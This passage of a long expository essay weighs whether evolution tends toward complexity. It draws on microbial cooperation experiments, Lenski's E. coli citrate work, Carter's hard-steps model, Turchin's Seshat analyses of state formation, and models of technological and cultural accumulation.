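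A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose two groups have 100 cells each, and half of the 200 cells are cooperators. Each cell leaves one descendant plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, but a cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because it helps others. The table gives the overall share of cooperators in the next generation, first if groups contribute in proportion to their growth, and then if each group has to supply half of it.

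| Cooperators in the two groups | Groups compete | Groups contribute equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 47% | 47% |
| 80% and 20% | 57% | 48% |
| 100% and 0% | 74% | 50% |

In the middle row, free riders do better than cooperators in both groups. Yet cooperators increase overall when groups compete, because the group with more of them grows to 244 cells while the other reaches 136. If each group contributes equally, this advantage disappears and cooperators decline. Competition also doesn't help cooperators if the groups are identical, as in the top row. The clonal groups in the bottom row differ as much as possible, and the cooperative one has no free riders.

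Groups compete whenever some leave more descendants than others, even if they never fight. In this model, cooperation spreads only if groups also differ in how much their members cooperate, so crediting the result to cooperation or competition alone makes little sense.

The kind of complexity that evolves, if any, also depends on what groups compete over. Selection for fast settling produced large clusters of similar cells, selection for small size on solid plates made the clusters shrink, and a penalty for switching tasks produced specialists. Cooperation seems to let selection shape the group as a whole, but selection then favours more kinds of parts only if they would help the group in its environment.

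This partly supports Stewart, who also relies on competition between groups. But it means extending his argument for larger cooperative organisations to the other kinds of complexity would require further evidence about what groups gain from those kinds.

### Groups that stall or fall apart

Many cooperative groups never become more complex. When *Dictyostelium* slime moulds gather into a fruiting body, some of their cells become sterile, but the moulds can also live as single cells for many generations. In an interview with the University of Oxford, Fisher said that for some organisms, being multicellular may be beneficial only during certain parts of the life cycle. These organisms then never make the full transition, because living alone still has large benefits.

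A full transition to multicellularity does not guarantee more kinds of cells either. The green alga *Volvox carteri* cannot complete its life cycle as a single cell, while the slime mould *Dictyostelium purpureum* can, yet Fisher and colleagues note that the two species have the same number of cell types.

Cooperation can also break down. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which another slime mould, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, lost the ability to form its fruiting body when researchers kept relatedness low. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues, in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?*, point out that mutants can arise even among genetically identical cells and destroy their cooperation.

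Snowflake yeast began to form a further level of organization, but free riders undid it. Herron (2019), in *New paper in Evolution*, reports that when researchers made conditions so harsh that few single clusters survived, the yeast evolved to gather into aggregates of hundreds of clusters, held together by protein and DNA. Moreno and Ofria explain that this material came from dying cells. Free riders could use it too, and the cooperation later collapsed. An aggregate could contain clusters from different lines, whereas the cells within each cluster were clones.

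Free riders do not always displace cooperators. Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, repeated the settling experiment with a dairy yeast. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within about 70 generations, and single cells persisted alongside them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes one such single-celled strain, which attaches to clusters and sinks with them but grows faster than they do.

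Defenders of a general trend, such as Stewart, can reply that not every lineage has to follow it. If one lineage keeps cooperating and builds on that cooperation, failures elsewhere do not reverse the trend. Groups may also remain simple until something else changes. Robin and colleagues argue that some transitions are necessary for later ones but cannot cause them alone. For example, animals and plants could not have evolved without eukaryotic cells, but active multicellular life may also have needed rising oxygen.

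This reply is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a stalled lineage might always be missing some further condition. It also leaves open how often cooperation leads to greater complexity. Fisher and colleagues count at least 25 origins of multicellularity, and Pentz and colleagues count more than 50. Complex multicellular bodies evolved only in animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. All five form their bodies from cells that stay together, but Fisher and colleagues found no statistically significant link between relatedness and this kind of complexity, because five cases are too few for a proper test.

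## Would evolution take the same course twice?

Multicellular life has evolved many times, but cells with a nucleus seem to have evolved only once. The difference matters for prediction. We can use the past to forecast what will happen under similar conditions if separate lineages usually arrive at similar results, but knowing what happened once helps much less if the results depend on accidents.

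In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He expected any replay to follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). His main evidence was the variety of animal body plans in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Only a few survive today, and *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) explains that Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. If *Pikaia*, an early relative of the vertebrates, had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people.

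Biologists call this dependence on particular earlier events contingency. It is separate from Gould's passive trend, because complexity could rise in every replay even if no two replays produced the same animals.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) describes his view that life offers a limited set of niches, each with a limited number of engineering solutions. He compares evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path downhill and always ends up in the ocean.

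His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar solutions in separate lineages. Dolphins, many fish and the extinct reptile *Ichthyosaurus* all evolved streamlined bodies. Light-detecting organs evolved in at least 49 animal lineages. Australian marsupials include counterparts of the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris adds the rotating motor that drives the tails of some microbes, which evolved separately in bacteria and archaea.

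### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can replay small parts of the history of life, but not all of it. On 24 February 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. According to *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015), researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid every day and freeze a sample every 75 days. The cells double between six and seven times a day to restore their numbers, so 75 days is about 500 generations.

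The populations changed in similar ways. All of them evolved larger cells that grow faster on glucose, their main food, often through changes in the same genes. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. But only half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

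The largest exception involved citrate, which is also in the liquid. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to do so, and it later grew to several times its previous size. The other 11 have not done so, although the experiment has now passed 80,000 generations, according to *The Forever Experiment* from Darwin's Spectre. One success in 12 shows that the outcome was not certain, but it is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%.

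### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, considers two explanations for why citrate use appeared so late and only once. It might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones.

The frozen samples made it possible to test whether the mutation was simply rare or depended on earlier changes. If it was simply rare, bacteria from every period should be equally likely to produce citrate users, whereas later bacteria should be more likely to if it depended on earlier changes. Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from 12 points in the population's history. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that they tested 40 trillion cells in all.

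According to the abstract reproduced in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), none of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced a mutant that could use citrate. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to produce one, and some change by generation 20,000 had raised the chance.

Later research explained part of this. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A mutation put a copy of the gene under the control of a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that access to citrate was harmful at first, but became slightly beneficial after the population adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells.

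Competition also mattered, because many other mutations brought large benefits early in the experiment, and a weak citrate user would probably have lost out to cells that carried them. Such mutations became rarer as the populations adapted. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the bacteria had to keep their potential to use citrate until this competition subsided.

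Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, got the same trait much faster. They grew bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with citrate and a little glucose or glycerol, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations. Even Lenski's strain, in a liquid equivalent to his, produced a citrate user after 63 days. They conclude that the trait was rare only because of Lenski's conditions, and that his experiment refutes Gould because the 12 populations otherwise evolved so similarly.

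One important difference was the schedule. Lenski's bacteria usually run out of glucose by the afternoon and get more the next day. Van Hofwegen and colleagues transferred their cultures once a week, so for most of the week a cell that could use citrate had a large food supply that its neighbours could not use.

Lenski's group claimed that, under the conditions of their experiment, the trait depended on history, and the research on acetate supports this. The faster experiments show that a different environment can make the same trait evolve almost routinely. These results are compatible because how much history matters can depend on the environment.

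The starting strain also mattered. Most of the 46 mutants came from the K-12 strain. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 paper by two of the critics, points out that K-12 needs one fewer mutation than Lenski's strain to make full use of citrate.

### Predictability at higher levels

Whether evolution repeats itself also depends on how precisely we describe the result. Orgogozo compares evolution to a gas in a container, whose pressure we can predict even though we can't predict the path of each molecule.

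RNA strands that are 30 units long and use only two of the four kinds of unit have about a billion possible sequences. According to a computer analysis that Orgogozo cites, they fold into only about 1,000 shapes. A forecaster might therefore predict the shape quite well, even with no hope of guessing the sequence.

Experiments show a similar pattern. When biologists grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at a high temperature for 2,000 generations, they found more than 1,000 different mutations, but most seemed to affect just two systems in the cell. In another experiment, eight populations of yeast adapted to a shortage of sulphate. The researchers sequenced 16 clones and found that 15 had extra copies of the same gene, while the last had other changes in that gene.

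*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) likewise finds that evolution often repeats changes to the same gene, but less often repeats the same mutation. Repetition is also less common among lineages with very different histories. Even a small historical difference can matter. In mosquitoes, a change in one protein gives high resistance to some insecticides. This change evolved in five species whose DNA needed one mutation to produce it, but not in 12 others that needed two. Before anyone sprayed insecticide, this difference in the DNA had no effect on the protein.

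Contingent events can still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that people use "contingent" both for events that are unlikely and for events that depend on others. In starving *E. coli*, some mutations help only after certain earlier ones, yet many populations acquire the same mutations. If the earlier mutation is very likely, so is the whole sequence.

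### Repeated evolution in the wild

Laboratory bacteria live in much simpler conditions than wild animals. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024) used 30 years of data on Californian stick insects, which can be plain green or have a white stripe. In all ten populations they followed most closely, a rise in the share of striped insects one year tended to lead to a fall the next, and vice versa.

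This pattern alone would be weak evidence of selection, because random errors in counting also produce it. An unusually high count is usually followed by a lower one. But a field experiment showed that rare forms have an advantage, probably because birds learn to look for the common one. Nosil and colleagues conclude that evolution is repeatable when it draws on variation that a population already has. Over longer periods, new forms depend on which mutations happen to arise, so evolution becomes harder to predict.

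Tobler and colleagues studied fish that had moved independently into springs full of hydrogen sulphide, a poison that kills most animals at very low concentrations. They compared the activity of 11,390 genes in ten such populations, whose lineages span 40 million years of evolution. Fish from springs with similar conditions, such as temperature and acidity, had responded more similarly, but close relatives had responded no more similarly than distant ones.

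Differences in how populations evolve are not always accidents, because two poisonous springs that look like the same environment to a biologist may favour different traits. Biologists can also overestimate how well an environment predicts traits if they collect only the examples that fit. Many animals that live in snow are white, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea is black. Orgogozo suggests that it may benefit from absorbing sunlight and have no predators to hide from.

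### From particular paths to general outcomes

Gould and Conway Morris can both be partly right, because evolution can be unlikely to repeat its exact path over a long period and still be likely to reach a particular outcome. If a history has 20 forks, and a replay has a 90% chance of going the same way at each one, the chance that it repeats the whole path is only about 12%. But if many paths lead to some kind of eye, and there is a 1% chance that an eye evolves somewhere in any given million years, the chance that none evolves in 500 million years is less than 1%.

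The second calculation assumes that the opportunity stays open and that many lineages can take it. This seems reasonable for eyes and streamlined bodies, but it is much less obvious for events that apparently happened only once, such as the origins of the genetic code, mitochondria and human intelligence. Orgogozo lists these among the main difficulties in extending the evidence for predictability to the whole history of life.

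### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that some of these events were extremely unlikely. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts, so he expected that intelligent life would typically take either much less time or much more to evolve.

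If intelligent life typically evolved in much less time than its star stays suitable for life, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically needed much more time, it would almost never appear before the star changed too much to support it. On the few planets where it did appear, it would usually appear late, as it did here. Carter preferred this second explanation, which implies that beings like us are very rare. We should not be surprised to live on one of those few planets, because the others have no intelligent life to observe them.

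Carter attributed the rarity to one or more "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if the odds are against it happening in the time allowed. The model gives each step a small, constant chance per year once the previous step has happened. If we consider only the planets where all *n* steps happen within a habitable period *T*, the expected gap is

T / (n + 1)

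This also holds for the time before the first step and the time left after the last, because the dates of the steps on successful planets are spread like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length. Making one step ten times harder makes success ten times rarer, but hardly changes when the steps happen on the planets that succeed.

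If the Earth stayed habitable for 10 billion years, our appearance near the halfway point would suggest a single hard step. But later research found that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about a billion years, long before the Sun changes drastically. If the habitable period is 5.4 billion years and there are five hard steps, the expected gap between steps is 0.9 billion years. The last step should then come at around 4.5 billion years, close to the Earth's present age.

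*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion.

This match is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts gaps that are equal only on average. With five steps in 5.4 billion years, the shortest of the six gaps would average 0.15 billion years and the longest 2.2 billion. The chance that all four gaps between the steps are at least half a billion years is only about 10%. So the candidate steps are spaced more evenly than the model would usually produce, perhaps partly because researchers have used even spacing to help choose them.

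### Did the Earth have to change first?

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, each development became likely once the environment allowed it, and the environment took billions of years to change.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Cells with a nucleus probably needed at least a little oxygen to evolve, and animals probably needed more. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need over half of today's level, which became reliably available only about 400 million years ago. On this evidence, people could not have appeared during about the first 91% of the Earth's history, whereas Carter assumed that they could have appeared at any time.

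Oxygen levels can explain why an evolutionary step did not happen earlier, but not why it happened at all. Mills and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They also need a different explanation for the first two steps, since life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis both began without oxygen in the air.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two accounts by adding delays after some steps, during which the next step cannot happen. Photosynthesis, for example, produced oxygen for perhaps half a billion years before much of it built up in the air. If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and people appeared 80% of the way through, the original model suggests four hard steps. Adding 1.5 billion years of delays lowers that estimate to two or three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis,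 the appearance of humans and, probably, cells with a nucleus.

### Steps that only look unique

If a step happened just once in four billion years, it may seem very unlikely. But Mills and colleagues describe three ways in which a fairly likely step could look unique today:

- **Lost lineages.** The step happened several times, but only one of the resulting lineages survived.
- **Competition.** The first lineage to take the step filled the available niches, so later attempts failed.
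- **Changed conditions.** The first lineage destroyed the conditions that had made the step possible. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis would now make it much harder for life to begin again.

A calculation shows how easily the first of these could happen. Suppose a step occurs ten times, and each resulting lineage has a 10% chance of lasting until today. If any survive, there is about a 60% chance that only one does, which would make the step look unique.

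Biologists long thought that the photosynthetic plastids of plants and algae had evolved only once from free-living bacteria. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago and now has compartments that some biologists regard as early plastids. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

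This is good evidence that at least one seemingly unique step could happen again. The argument is weaker for cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), because nobody has found a second surviving lineage. Some biologists also doubt that the ancestors of today's eukaryotes drove similar cells to extinction. If we assume that every missing lineage existed but left no trace, the argument becomes almost impossible to refute.

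### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any particular step might have been impossible until the environment was right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence, without hard steps, if the gaps between steps were similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left.

This argument is weaker because the hard-steps model allows the gaps to vary widely. The coincidence would also be less surprising if slow changes in the planet and the Sun controlled both when complex life could begin and when it must end.

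Hanson also argues from the apparent emptiness of the universe. He estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If every step up to humans was likely, something else must make such civilisations rare. He suggests "try-once" steps, in which a system has only one chance to reach the right state and cannot leave the state it settles into. For example, a planet might form with the wrong mass or chemistry. Otherwise, the main obstacle must lie ahead of us, between a civilisation like ours and one that spreads through space.

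Mills and colleagues answer that the failure to find signals is not puzzling, because searches have covered too little of the sky and too few kinds of signal. This reply is reasonable for civilisations like ours, which would be hard to detect. It is less convincing for civilisations that rebuild whole galaxies, but we do not know whether any civilisation can do that.

### Looking at other planets

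The atmospheres of distant planets could provide better evidence, since Mills and Watson make different predictions about planets similar to the Earth.

| | Life without oxygen in the air | Life with plenty of oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Rare | Rare |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step | May be common | Rare |
| There are no hard steps | Common on younger planets | Common on older planets |

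Finding no oxygen on 20 suitable old planets would count heavily against the last row. Even if only half of such planets had oxygen, the chance of finding none would be about one in a million. Watson says finding oxygen could count against the hard-steps model, but warns that oxygen can also form without life. Astronomers should therefore also look for gases such as methane, because oxygen and methane do not last long together unless something keeps producing them.

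These observations would test the earlier steps better than the later ones. Oxygen in a planet's air would not show whether the planet had cells with a nucleus, let alone animals.

### Using one history to forecast others

Convergence alone does not imply a direction towards complexity, because separate populations can also lose the same trait. Biologists examined 13 populations of stickleback fish with a reduced pelvis and found that nine had independently lost DNA from the same short region. Under stable conditions, it is safer to predict that organisms will become better adapted, as all of Lenski's populations did.

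The hard-steps model raises a more serious problem for Stewart, who expects life on other planets to go through the same series of fusions. If the evolution of cells with a nucleus was a hard step, life on most inhabited planets would never get beyond bacteria. Our past contains a long series of successful fusions partly because we could not exist without them. That makes the series weaker evidence of a general tendency and gives us less reason to expect it to continue.

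The model also cannot predict when the next step will happen. Adding 0.9 billion years to today's date would be a mistake, because the gaps have this expected length only if we already know that every step succeeds in time. A step that has the same small chance every year does not become more likely after a long wait. If Mills and colleagues are right, we can sometimes work out the earliest possible date for a development from the conditions it needs, but the actual date may be much later. The pace of past steps is also a poor guide to what people do next. Hanson expects that if humanity ever spreads through space, it will probably take far less than a million years.

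What evolves is easiest to predict when physics allows few good solutions. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa will be streamlined like sharks and porpoises. He may well be right, but his prediction does not tell us whether Europa has any swimmers. It also relies on a solution that has already evolved many times on Earth. Convergence is much less useful for predicting functions that have never evolved, which Kauffman says nobody can list.

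## Cooperation and growth in human societies and technology

States are easier to compare than cells with a nucleus, because they arose more than once. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) count about a dozen regions where people began to farm independently after the last Ice Age. Cities later grew in many parts of the world. Researchers can compare these histories to see whether similar causes had similar effects, although the histories were not completely separate, since horses, weapons and ideas spread between societies.

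A state is not completely fused like a body, because its citizens can still have children without it. *Human societal development* proposes that societies are partway through a transition to such fusion, and predicts that they will exert more control over their members as they grow more complex. Whether or not this is right, a state adds nested levels when it groups villages into provinces, and specialised parts when it appoints judges and tax collectors.

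### Do the measures rise together?

Much of the evidence comes from Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information about past societies. Its basic unit is the polity, which *Rise of the war machines* defines as any independent political unit, from a single village to an empire. Seshat's founders include Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist and now builds mathematical models of history.

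In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity that structures global variation in human social organization* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues compared 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, such as population, levels of administration, writing and money, and then calculated the weighted sum of the nine that accounted for the most variation between societies. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation, whereas the best sum of nine unrelated measures would have accounted for little more than a ninth. According to Scheidel's *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), Turchin's 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation* reports 79% for 536 polities.

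If an ancient society had a large population, we can guess fairly safely that it also had officials and some way of keeping records. But three of the nine measures only measure size (population, territory and the largest settlement), and a society can grow without gaining levels or specialised parts. The measures also do not always rise at the same time. Shin and colleagues find that societies first grew mainly in scale, then improved their information processing and economies, and then grew in scale again. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 societies from a version of the same database and found two clearly separate types, which suggests that societies changed abruptly more than gradually.

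*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies can lose complexity, but that increases appear to be more common, as we would expect in a driven trend. This pattern doesn't tell us what drives the trend.

### A test of rival causes

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested 17 possible causes of complexity on 373 societies from 35 regions, between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Theories differ on whether states grew because they did useful things, such as managing irrigation or trade, or because of class conflict, war, religion or agriculture. The researchers used each society's features in one century to predict its scale, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government in the next. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of causes, using a score that rewards a close fit and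 penalises extra variables.

| Possible cause | Scale | Levels of hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |
| Variety of military technology | Not significant | Clear | Clear |
| Yield of agriculture | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Time since farming began | Strong | Strong | Not significant |
| Irrigation, public works, markets or money | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |

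A 10-point gap in score is usually enough to dismiss the worse model. The best models that combined agriculture with useful state functions scored 23 to 63 points worse than the top-ranked models.

The best-performing models also explained about 90% of the variation among societies not used to fit them. This is partly because a large state is usually still large a century later. Without the terms for a society's own past, the models explained between 58% and 71% of the variation.

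The fitted equation for scale shows what the result implies about timing:

next S = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W

Here S is the present scale, A is the yield in tonnes per hectare and L is the number of years since farming began. W is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive, and 2 once both have arrived. One extra unit of scale means a society about ten times as large.

Suppose a region harvests 1 tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years. Its scale settles at about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and at about 6 with both, a difference that makes the society some 27 times as large. More than half of the increase in scale happens in the first three centuries. These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded, but they agree with the historical record, in which empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared in the major regions of Eurasia three or four centuries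 after cavalry did.

Someone who knew this equation in 900 BCE could therefore have forecast reasonably well when very large empires would form in a region that had just acquired cavalry, but could not have used it to predict the invention of cavalry. As Turchin and colleagues note, people invented mounted warfare only once, on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Farming predicts the timing of large states even less precisely. They most often appeared about 2,000 years after farming began, and 23% of the regions that were farming by 500 BCE still had no large state by 1500 CE.

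### How war can favour cooperation

A soldier in an army of 50,000 hardly affects who wins but may well be killed, so each soldier would be safer at home. But if everyone stays at home, the state falls. War therefore creates the same free-rider problem as Stewart's public goods, and it also destroys states that fail to solve it.

Suppose half of all states have institutions that get people to pay taxes and serve in the army. These states have a 90% chance of surviving each century, and the others have a 60% chance. After five centuries, 59% of the cooperative states remain, compared with 8% of the others, so cooperative states make up 88% of the survivors. This happens even if no state changes its institutions. In practice it can happen faster, because threatened states copy their rivals and conquerors impose their institutions on the defeated.

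This process favours cooperation within states, not between them, and it does not necessarily improve the lives of their people. According to a summary of Turchin's theory by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where he works, competition between societies led to oppression and inequality as well as to institutions that improve welfare. Conquest can also add a level of hierarchy, with the conquered contributing only because they are threatened.

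War does not always increase cooperation. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, argues that differences in how societies got food initially made some more cooperative than others. Galor says war turned existing cooperative habits into lasting institutions, but often deepened divisions where people lacked those habits. Cooperation can also grow peacefully. In a model from *The cultural evolution of large-scale human cooperation*, groups climb a "cooperation ladder" as their growing populations make new and more rewarding joint projects possible.

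Complexity may be a cause of cooperation as well as a result. Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large scale societies* that people in dense populations meet too many others to rely on personal knowledge, so they need rules and offices. Their model predicts that territory grows as population to the power of 5/6, and complexity as population to the power of 1/6. A population 64 times as large would occupy 32 times the land and have twice the complexity. Data on hundreds of polities support these predictions, although matching exponents cannot show whether the rules or the cooperation came first.

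### Disputes over the data

Critics of the Seshat database have a very strong example in a 2019 *Nature* paper, in which several of the database's architects reported that complex societies came before gods who punish wrongdoing. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Beheim and colleagues found that most of the relevant data were missing, and that the original team had counted missing evidence as evidence that such gods were absent. The result reversed when Beheim and colleagues used only the observed data. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021.

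The team analysed the question again in 2022. According to the Complexity Science Hub, they found that war and available resources helped produce both complexity and moralising religion, so neither had to cause the other.

The test of 17 causes does not repeat the mistake, because it fills gaps in the data with a range of plausible values rather than treating them as absences. One weakness is that it uses the variety of a society's weapons and armour as a proxy for the intensity of war, while Turchin and colleagues themselves describe that variety as a measure of cooperative investment in defence. To that extent, the test uses one form of cooperation to predict the growth of states.

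The result for iron and cavalry is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since stateless people could make the weapons and ride the horses. But both spread across the connected middle of Eurasia along with much else, and testing statistically whether one thing helps to predict another cannot rule out a third cause that spread along the same routes. The Americas provide a partial check. The Aztecs had no horses and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, but the Incas built an enormous empire without horses, and Scheidel doubts that llamas do much to explain it.

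Independent checks are also scarce. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that Turchin wrote or co-wrote 35% of the 127 works they surveyed in the field. Scheidel adds that historians, who know the individual cases best, mostly ignore this research. The evidence that war and farming helped states grow is good but comes from a narrow group of researchers, and the claim that little else mattered is considerably weaker.

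### Technology as a combination of parts

Turchin and colleagues cite an analysis in which military technology grew with world population and with a society's closeness to the main routes across Eurasia and Africa. This fits two older ideas about how technology develops. Military technology did not depend on the size or government of the society that used it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, and that each can then become part of something else. A jet engine contains a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and each of these contains smaller devices. Technology therefore gains nested levels, much as life does.

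Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had tested the idea on a computer in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006). Their program began with a very simple logic circuit and joined circuits at random. It kept those that came closer to meeting a list of needs, and used them as parts. It eventually built circuits that could add eight-digit binary numbers, though it would have had almost no chance of finding them in a single step. The simpler needs on the list were essential, because the circuits that met them were used to build the more complex ones.

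Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give rough counts that suggest how the variety of human tools has grown. Our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and several hundred by 15,000 years ago. The Mesopotamians had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 5,000 years ago, and there are billions today. The first and last figures are hard to compare because nobody has settled what counts as a separate tool.

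The parts of a machine do not cooperate as cells do. A turbine does not reproduce, and it does not benefit if other parts do its share of the work. Technology can therefore gain levels without cooperation among its parts. Any cooperation is among the people who make and share the technology.

### More people, more skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that larger groups keep and improve more skills. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger group has more chances of such a success. The average skill then changes each generation by roughly

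β(ln N + 0.58) − α

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is five times β, skill improves only in groups of more than about 80 people. If α is seven times β, the group needs more than about 600. A skill that is moderately harder to copy can therefore require a much larger population, and a group that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours can lose skills it once had.

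Henrich's main example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from the rest of Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014). Novices learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, then passed on what they knew to the next group, for ten laboratory "generations". Some could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. Skill rose steadily among those with five teachers but did not improve among those with one. In a second experiment, which started with people trained to tie difficult knots, skill declined faster among learners with one teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

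These results are clear evidence about access to teachers but less direct evidence about population size, because a person in a large population may still learn from only a few others.

The main criticism, made by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), is that outside the laboratory, people in small societies often learn from their parents, not from the best expert. They also cite studies of hunter-gatherers in which the number and complexity of tools did not depend on population size. A harsh environment, where a failed hunt can mean starvation, was a better predictor. In Tasmania, people may have given up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time. Where large populations do have more technology, the technology may have come first and allowed the population to grow by feeding more people.

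The theory seems strongest as a claim about contact between people. People who can learn from many others have more ideas to combine, but a large population alone may add little.

### Turney's conditions for major transitions

Both biological and cultural evolution appear in Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. The standard recipe for natural selection requires variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. Turney thinks this is not enough for evolution that keeps producing new things, because it takes the number of levels as fixed. His five conditions are:

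- **Reproduction.** New individuals or objects copy one parent or blend several.
- **Fission and fusion.** Wholes can split, and separate things can become parts of a new whole.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants leave more descendants than others.
- **Cooperation.** Something makes the parts give up some of their own success to support the whole.
- **Heritable variation.** Changes can pass to later generations, including changes in how parts join or cooperate.

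Turney checked these conditions against seven of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions, the origin of language and seven cultural transitions. The cultural transitions include the domestication of plants and animals, metalworking, the plough, fossil fuels and information technology. For example, farming supported larger settlements, which he counts as a fusion. Larger settlements allowed people to specialise, and specialists had to rely on one another, which he counts as enforced cooperation.

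All 15 cases fitted the conditions, but the test was not demanding, because Turney applied them after the fact and did not look for cases where they held and no transition followed. He also uses the conditions loosely. He describes farming as a fusion of people with their crops, and he treats dependence as a source of cooperation, although the proteins in the fungal pump came to depend on one another through losses alone.

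Turney looked for conditions that make transitions possible, not for those that make them probable. His list could help someone judge whether a system can form new levels, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular century. Predicting when one will form requires a model that includes rates.

### An equation for the adjacent possible

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study such a model. It turns the adjacent possible into a count of how many combinations the existing items allow:

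M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ α(i) C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to i = M(t)

- M(t) is the number of items at step t. They can be tools, species, patents or songs.
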